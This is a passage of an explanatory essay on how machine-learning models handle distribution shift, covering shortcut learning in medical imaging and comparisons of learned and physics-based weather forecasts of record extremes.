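When no data source covers a condition, developers can sometimes create examples of it by altering existing data, a technique called augmentation, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN's shifted views. They have to know how each alteration affects the correct output. A mirrored image of a cat keeps its label, but a mirrored road sign may need a new one because "left" can become "right".

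Training on altered images may not improve robustness much beyond the chosen alteration. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted images and found that the networks beat people on the distortions used in training but did very badly on others. For example, training on images with random black and white pixels didn't help with another type of noise, even though the two look similar to the human eye. Taori and colleagues likewise found that robustness to artificial corruptions did little to predict robustness to natural distribution shifts in photographs.

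Domain randomisation applies the same idea in a simulator. The developer randomly varies details such as textures, lighting and friction, hoping that the real world will fall within the range of variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues used it in 2017 to train a network to locate simple objects on a table. The network trained only on simulated images, many with unrealistic colours, yet it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

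In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube using a version of domain randomisation that automatically widened the ranges of simulated conditions whenever the network performed well enough. The real hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts at moderately scrambled cubes and 20% at the hardest ones. It also coped to some extent with disturbances that weren't in the simulation, such as a rubber glove on the hand. Randomisation can therefore help with conditions the developer didn't list, but nobody can tell from the list how far this benefit extends.

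### What pretraining can and can't fix

Most developers can't build a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, so they take a model someone else has pretrained and fine-tune it on their own, narrower data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes a rule of thumb that pretraining improves extrapolation but doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

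A simple model shows why. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results to get a score s. For an answer y of +1 or −1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and each step of training changes wⱼ in proportion to

y xⱼ / (1 + e^(ys))

If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, the gradient for its weight is always zero and the weight never changes. Suppose the feature measures glare from street lamps and all the fine-tuning photographs show daytime scenes. The weight for glare then keeps its pretrained value, which determines how the model treats night scenes. For features that do vary in the fine-tuning data, training until the loss reaches its minimum leads to the same predictions whatever the starting weights. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model will learn to use the background, however good its starting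 weights were.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used altered ImageNet images to test when pretraining improves robustness. In one test, each class tended to have its own colour tint during training, but tint was unrelated to class at test time. Every tinted test image could have appeared in training, and pretraining gave almost no effective robustness. In another test, they turned the test images upside down, which was new to the model, and pretraining helped substantially.

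The rebuilt ImageNet test set also fits the rule. Its photographs look like the originals, so a model hardly has to extrapolate. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, including one pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, the highest effective robustness on the new set was 1.8 points.

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data can be small as long as they contain no misleading cues. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A pretrained model fine-tuned on CelebA to recognise blond hair had little effective robustness, as measured by accuracy on the worst-performing combination of sex and hair colour. The researchers then took 32 photographs of women and used image-editing software to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning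 on these 64 images gave high accuracy and much greater robustness, even though none showed a man.

The rule has not been proved for large networks. Fine-tuning usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so the model can keep part of its pretrained starting point even for features that vary. Fine-tuning can also reduce the effective robustness that pretraining provided, although some training methods preserve more of it. In language tasks, pretrained models can sometimes overcome a misleading cue if the fine-tuning data include a few counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with their rule, because the model extrapolates from those few cases.

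### Current vision-language models

The experiments that removed similar images or whole styles trained CLIP models from scratch on fewer than about 200 million images. Current vision-language models, which can also describe images and answer questions about them, train on far more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their 2024 result to hold at larger scales because the loss was steady between 4 and 57 million images. This extrapolation is reasonable, but no one has run the same experiment on a leading commercial model. That would require retraining the model without a particular style, and outside researchers usually can't even check which styles the training data contain.

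Recent tests mostly measure how accuracy changes under specified conditions, without controlling the training data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced DeepBench, which uses a language model to choose realistic image corruptions for a particular setting. The robustness of CLIP-like models varied widely across six real-world settings, so a good general score is a poor substitute for testing a model under the conditions where it will be used.

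*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes robustness on tasks other than image classification as underexplored. When a model answers questions about images, the wording can shift as well as the image, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark's unfamiliar images and still fail when a user rewords a question.

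## Why do models rely on cues that stop working elsewhere?

Models can fail in new conditions because their training data have gaps. They can also fail because they rely on a pattern that is common in the training data, as ALVINN did when it steered by the ditch. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave this second problem its usual name, shortcut learning, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of it, and that animals and students take shortcuts too.

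### Land birds and water birds

Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), contains a deliberate shortcut. Its makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The model has to classify each bird as a land bird or a water bird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the water birds in the training data appear in front of water, and 95% of the land birds appear in front of forest. Only about 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, and 56 of those show a water bird on land.

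A rule based only on the background would classify a bird as a water bird if the background is water and as a land bird otherwise. This rule is right on 95% of new images that pair birds and backgrounds in the same proportions as the training set, but it is wrong on every bird shown against the other kind's usual background. The Waterbirds test set pairs each kind of bird equally often with each background, so the rule scores 50% there.

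A rule that recognised the bird itself would score 100% everywhere, so ERM does have some reason to prefer it. A small calculation shows how weak that reason becomes. Take a logistic regression with two cues, background and bird, and suppose the bird cue is always right. Before training, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Once the model has learned to trust the background 95% of the time, the loss is

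−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

Learning the background alone has removed over 70% of the loss. Each training step raises the weight on the bird cue in proportion to the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. That average starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 once the model has learned the background, so each step then raises the bird cue's weight by about four fifths less than at the start.

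Networks tend to learn simple functions first, so they tend to use the background before the bird. Water and forest differ in colour and texture across much of the image, whereas recognising the bird requires learning from pixels what many species look like. If the two cues were equally easy to learn, a network would rely more on the bird from the start, because the bird is the more accurate cue.

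The remaining training signal doesn't have to make the network learn to recognise the birds either. A large network can memorise the 240 exceptions, which brings the training loss close to zero and leaves almost nothing to drive further learning, but it will still get new exceptions wrong. Real networks usually learn something about both cues, so 0% accuracy on new exceptions is the extreme case. Developers can also give the rare groups more weight in training.

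### Same data, different random seeds

In the bird example, the right rule beats the shortcut on ordinary test data by only five points, and sometimes several rules do equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently in new conditions, and which one the developer gets depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number the software uses to generate random choices like the initial weights.

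D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times and changed only the seed. They then ran stress tests, which are tests on inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
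| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Everyday objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models' accuracy varied about 24 times as much across random seeds on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A developer couldn't have picked the better models in advance, because accuracy on ordinary images was at most weakly related to accuracy on corrupted ones. The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet, the most natural of these shifts. Pretraining on 300 million images raised accuracy on pixelated images to 55.5% and cut the spread to 0.8 points, but the spread on images with changed contrast rose to 1.9 points.

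D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model for diabetic eye disease ten times with different random seeds, then tested the resulting models on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more between models on the new camera type than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

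Some shortcuts result from the training data, whatever the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate model for those training data would have to use the ink. Retraining with another seed should then produce the same defect, whereas models from an underspecified procedure should differ in how they fail.

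### A pneumonia model and three hospitals

The classic medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), for which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

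They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A convolutional network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, while NIH supplied about 80% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have scored 0.861.

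The network could have learned to do this. When Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, it was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient identified the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image. A further network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. A model developed and used at only one hospital can therefore have the same problem.

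Zech and colleagues then tested whether the pneumonia network really used the hospital as a cue. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and gave every group an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each group:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
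|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the two hospitals, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This pattern is hard to explain unless the network used a shortcut. It is less clear that the shortcut made the Indiana results worse, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals did slightly better in Indiana than the networks trained on one (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725). Much of the gap between 0.931 and 0.815 therefore seems to come from an inflated score at the two training hospitals.

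### Recent external validations

Testing a medical model on patients from somewhere else is called external validation. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the same NIH collection and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the network with the same architecture as Zech and colleagues used, average AUROC fell from 0.857 on the NIH data to 0.824 at Stanford across the eight findings that could be compared. Across the ten findings available for Hanoi, its average AUROC rose from 0.829 on the NIH data to 0.893.

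The thresholds, the scores above which the model reports a finding, did much worse. The researchers had set them on NIH data. At NIH, the network detected 42% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), but at Stanford it detected 1 of 121. Almost all the Stanford patients with oedema scored below the threshold, even though the network still usually scored them higher than patients without it (its AUROC for oedema there was 0.83). A hospital could fix much of this by resetting the threshold on a sample of its own patients.

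Models that work from clinical measurements also lose accuracy. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that classifies pregnant women's risk from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. Its AUROC fell from 0.964 on its own Asian data to 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. At a threshold that correctly cleared 80% of lower-risk women, the share of high-risk women it identified fell from 95.7% to 74.5%.

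Among the third of the Nigerian women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was only 0.581, but this estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.430 to 0.732. Women selected for high glucose also differ less from each other in glucose, so the model has less to rank them by even if nothing else has changed. The choice of training data made a clear difference, as models trained on one public source kept an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while models trained on another fell to 0.816.

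Pooled results suggest that performance losses are common but vary in size. Yesil's *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (2026) summarises a review of 28 studies of models that predict dangerous cooling during surgery. Their average C-index (the same as an AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. The loss was smaller in a review of 39 studies of models that tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans, where sensitivity fell from 88.9% to 83.8% and specificity from 83.0% to 80.7% (Yesil, *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, 2026).

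Yesil attributes the hypothermia result to "local overfitting". The averages don't establish that cause, and the Nigerian figures don't show that the maternal model used a shortcut.

### What else can lower a score?

A different mix of patients (a subpopulation shift) can cause a fall this large by itself. For example, a model might have an AUROC of 0.95 for telling severe cases from healthy people and 0.75 for telling mild cases from healthy people. Its overall AUROC would then be 0.91 at a hospital where 80% of the ill patients are severe cases and 0.79 at one where only 20% are.

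The mix can also change within one hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a partly different period.

Prevalence is easier to rule out as the cause of the fall in AUROC in Nigeria. Pure label shift changes the proportion of ill people but not how ill or healthy people score, so the AUROC stays the same. A different proportion of high-risk women could still account for part of the calibration error.

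Differences in labelling can raise or lower a model's score. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made mistakes, while in Hanoi five radiologists agreed on each label. Chapagai and colleagues think the cleaner labels are a likely reason for the higher AUROC in Hanoi. In the 2018 data, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, so "pneumonia" didn't mean quite the same thing at each hospital.

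A higher score at a new site does not prove that a model is robust. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare chest X-ray findings, every method scored higher on the external images than on the internal ones. But there were only 79 external images, which the organisers had specially selected, and they showed a different mix of findings.

### Evidence for a shortcut

To blame a model's failure on a shortcut, researchers have to identify a cue and show that the model uses it. They can first check whether the cue helps predict the answer. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* does this by trying to predict heart attacks from the brand, software version, location and cart number of the recording machine. If those details don't predict heart attacks, they can't be much of a shortcut, but even if they do, the model may not be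 using them.

Researchers can also compare a model's performance on patients with and without the cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray often means someone has already made the diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUROC for collapsed lungs of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a medical variant of CLIP.

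This is weak evidence that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Software marked the drains in images without a collapsed lung, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected. In their comparison, the group with drains also includes many patients without a collapsed lung. Detecting a drain can't distinguish these patients from the others in the group, so a model could rely heavily on drains without scoring higher there.

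Researchers can test for cues without naming them in advance by covering part of the image. If a model trained on X-rays with the lungs covered still detects lung disease, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, models trained without the relevant region almost always dropped to an AUROC near 0.5 on data from elsewhere, as expected if their cues were specific to the original data. But models trained on the relevant region alone often dropped to about the same level, so cues outside that region can't explain the whole loss. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* reports a COVID-19 model's results at an outside hospital and acknowledges that these results can't fully exclude a shortcut without such masking tests.

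A more direct test is to change the cue while leaving the disease alone. If erasing a drain from an X-ray lowers the model's score for a collapsed lung, the model was using the drain, provided the editing changed nothing else. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays for such tests. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) applies a related test to the Waterbirds dataset. It alters an image until the bird classifier's output changes, then measures how much the outputs of separate land and water classifiers also change. For an ordinarily trained bird classifier, the outputs changed together, which indicates that the bird classifier relied on background features.

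The experiment with five groups of patients provides stronger evidence, because Zech and colleagues changed the link between cue and disease in the training data and the network's behaviour changed as a result. Each hospital kept the same scanners and labelling method throughout, so differences between hospitals in these can't explain why the results varied between the groups. Few developers can run such an experiment, since it requires retraining the model and knowing which cue to vary.

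Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, are a poor way to find these cues. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, then combined this with the model's confidence to predict which answers were wrong. Adding the heatmaps raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.011, because false alarms usually drew on the chest just as correct findings did. A chest drain is also in the chest, so a heatmap concentrated there wouldn't show that the model was relying on the drain.

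External validation can also miss a model's reliance on such a cue. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that relies on seeing a drain could do well at one hospital after another. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department such a model might miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet.

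## Do physics equations still forecast better when weather breaks records?

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between learned models and written equations. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations of motion and heat to calculate how its state changes over time. A learned model instead relies on patterns found in decades of past weather. The equations apply at 41 degrees just as they do at 31, so the physics-based model should have the advantage when a heatwave is hotter than anything in the local training data.

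### HRES against three learned models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this worldwide in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Their physics model was HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models included GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model.

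The researchers defined the record for each land grid cell and calendar month as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, 162,751 values broke a heat record, 32,991 a cold record and 53,345 a wind record. Each value is for one cell at one time, so a single heatwave accounts for many of them.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the previous record. The pattern was the same in 2018.

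Zhang and colleagues concluded that current learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advised that "one should not rely solely on AI" for high-risk applications.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

A more controlled test is to remove extreme weather from the training data and see how well the model can still forecast it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5.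 They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

FourCastNet trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. When it was trained without the strong cyclones, the storms in its forecasts started to intensify and then stalled, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in training, the model weakened it. Its forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as the full version's, so standard scores would not have revealed the problem. A control version trained without a random quarter of the samples, but with all the strong cyclones, did about as well as the full version, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause.

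When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the North Atlantic or only the Western Pacific from the training data, the model could still forecast some of the Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from the other one. Winter storms outside the tropics remained in the training data and reach equally low pressures, but they didn't help in the same way. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

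### Rain in Dubai

A local record can resemble weather that a global model has trained on elsewhere. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 mm.

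The training data included many storms of the same type from other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms "translocation". They found no evidence that the models instead extrapolated from weaker local storms. Because of the cost, they didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, so the evidence for translocation is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the Dubai rain quite accurately, so the storm isn't evidence against physics models.

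Zhang and colleagues count records locally, and their test doesn't distinguish records that resemble weather seen elsewhere from those that don't. FourCastNet had no similar example of a Category 5 cyclone from any region once all the strong cyclones were removed from its training data.

### Why a perfect forecast of the mean looks too cool

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that HRES and the learned models in Zhang and colleagues' test were forecasting different things. HRES runs a single physical simulation, which gives one way the weather could turn out. The learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 38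 has a squared error of 4 either way. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. Training therefore favours 38, even though it is not one of the possible temperatures.

Now suppose the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 2, and the old record is 40. The best possible forecast of the mean is 38. Over all such days its errors average zero, but an evaluation that keeps only the record days gives a different picture:

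| Days kept | Share of days | Average temperature | Amount by which a forecast of 38 is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above 40 | 16% | 41.1 | 3.1 |
| Above 42 | 2.3% | 42.7 | 4.7 |
| Above 44 | 0.1% | 44.6 | 6.6 |

Even a perfect forecast of the mean, with no cap on its predictions, appears about 3 degrees too low on record days, and the apparent error grows the further the temperature exceeds the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this, so growing underprediction isn't by itself evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

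The argument explains why the learned models looked too mild, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES looked better. If HRES drew one temperature at random from the same distribution, its forecasts for the record days would also average 38, and their scatter would make its typical error larger. HRES could do better on those days only if it had extra information about them, tended to predict extremes in general, or benefited from the data used for scoring.

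This objection mostly doesn't apply to the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues used the same storms to test versions of one model that had been trained in the same way on different data. Selecting extreme storms can make all the versions look too weak, but it can't explain why only the version trained without strong cyclones stalled.

### Which data count as the truth?

No dataset gives the exact temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the learned models against ERA5 and scoring HRES against its own starting states. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES states, and HRES still forecast record-breaking events more accurately.

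Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. They kept the set of records fixed, using ERA5, and changed only the data from which they calculated the errors. For forecasts two days ahead, the typical (root mean square) errors on records were:

| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES states | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
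| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, each type of model does better when the researchers score it against the data it is closest to. HRES's advantage on wind is more robust, but part of it probably comes from predicting extremes more often, which an evaluation restricted to observed records doesn't penalise because it leaves out false alarms. Measured against ERA5, HRES predicted 43% of the wind records that occurred and GraphCast predicted 22%, but only 25% of the wind records that HRES predicted occurred, compared with 62% of GraphCast's.

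Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also checked cases where both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' version of that check, which model did better on heat again depended on the data used for scoring, and GraphCast had smaller wind errors against ERA5.

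### Scoring a probability

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by predicting probabilities. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time that differ slightly, for example in their starting states. If 15 of its 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. ECMWF's physics ensemble has 50 members, and Google's WeatherNext 2, a learned model trained to predict the whole range of outcomes, has 64 in these tests.

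The Brier score for a forecast probability p is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Exaggerating the probability makes the average score worse. If the true probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.30. The average covers all days, so false alarms count as well as misses.

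The Brier score ignores how far the temperature exceeds the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed temperature y was at most z and 0 otherwise. Researchers start the integral at the old record to focus on extremes. This threshold-weighted score still penalises a forecast of 41 degrees on a day that reaches 44.

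### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022, using the 1979–2017 records and scoring them against the HRES states. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, another learned ensemble from Google. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw output.

The correction replaces the physics ensemble, which has mean m and variance s², with a normal distribution. The new mean is a + bm plus a seasonal adjustment, and the new variance is γ + δs². Wessel and colleagues fitted these coefficients to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time. If the physics model always forecasts temperatures a degree too low in some valley, for example, the coefficient a can correct the error.

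| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead | Records observed for each one forecast, 72 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and its threshold-weighted score was better by a similar amount. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every member of the physics ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier, but the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

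The third column of the table covers only days on which a record fell, so it doesn't show false alarms. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, partly because it forecast almost 40% too many. The Brier score penalises this, so the correction closes only part of the gap in that score. WeatherNext 2's larger number of members doesn't explain its low miss rate, since the corrected ensemble did as well with 51.

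The results also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, though not at 84. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither learned model had trained on directly. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 beat the raw physics ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. It still leads, but the 24% figure seems to overstate by how much.

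### Deeper records and wind

Wessel and colleagues' records have another weakness as a test of extrapolation. They date from 1979–2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so some of the "records" may have been within the local range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records from 1979–2021 and then raised the threshold in steps scaled to how much monthly extremes vary locally from year to year. They tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2.

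For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores against ERA5 were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble's with the threshold at the old record, and 55–62% better with it two standard deviations higher. This growing advantage is limited evidence that the learned models extrapolate well, because only 28 observations were that extreme. The physics ensemble also predicted about eight times as many of these extreme records as occurred, so much of the learned models' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect that part of the growing advantage comes from a mismatch between the physics model's climate and ERA5's, although the advantage for records broken by a large margin mostly persisted when forecasts were scored against the HRES states.

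The results for wind were more mixed. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 16–19% at the old record, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, and for winds two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 and one other learned ensemble had fallen about 5% behind the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

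### Better tracks, weaker winds

Learned models fall short on wind in tropical cyclones, too. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated the model behind WeatherNext 2 on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, it gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds for most of the forecast period, while the physics ensemble stayed closer to the HRES states.

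The training data may explain this. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the learned model's wind speeds resembled ERA5's even though its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES states, which have stronger winds. Although its winds were too weak, the model reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the HRES states.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a global learned model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. The model forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physics model, even though its input was coarser than that of ordinary global models. Learned models therefore don't inevitably forecast winds that are too weak. This result doesn't show whether such a model could forecast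 a cyclone stronger than any in its database, which FourCastNet failed to do.

### Physics in the starting conditions

The best learned ensembles now forecast record heat a few days ahead better than ECMWF's physics ensemble did in 2022. That comparison covers only one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, also relies indirectly on physics equations. Every forecast needs an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, and observations alone leave gaps, so ECMWF combines them with a short physics forecast. WeatherNext 2 starts from that estimate and was trained on decades of past weather reconstructed in the same way.

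A weather service that switched off its physics model would also lose the starting states these learned models need, so the comparison tests learned patterns against equations only for the step from today's weather to next week's. Models that forecast directly from observations have begun to appear, but the ensembles that forecast record heat better in 2022 were not among them.

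## Do language models generalise beyond the patterns in their training text?

When researchers removed every strong cyclone from a weather model's training data, the model extrapolated poorly. Such a test is much harder to run on a large language model, which trains on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Outsiders rarely know what that text contains, so they often can't tell whether the model worked out the answer to a hard question or copied it from a web page. Much of the clearest evidence therefore comes from smaller models that researchers trained on data they generated themselves.

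### New combinations, longer inputs and new rules

Suppose a model has learned to turn commands into actions. Its training data include "walk twice", which means WALK WALK, and "jump", which means JUMP. It could then face at least three kinds of novelty:

- a new combination of known parts, such as "jump twice"
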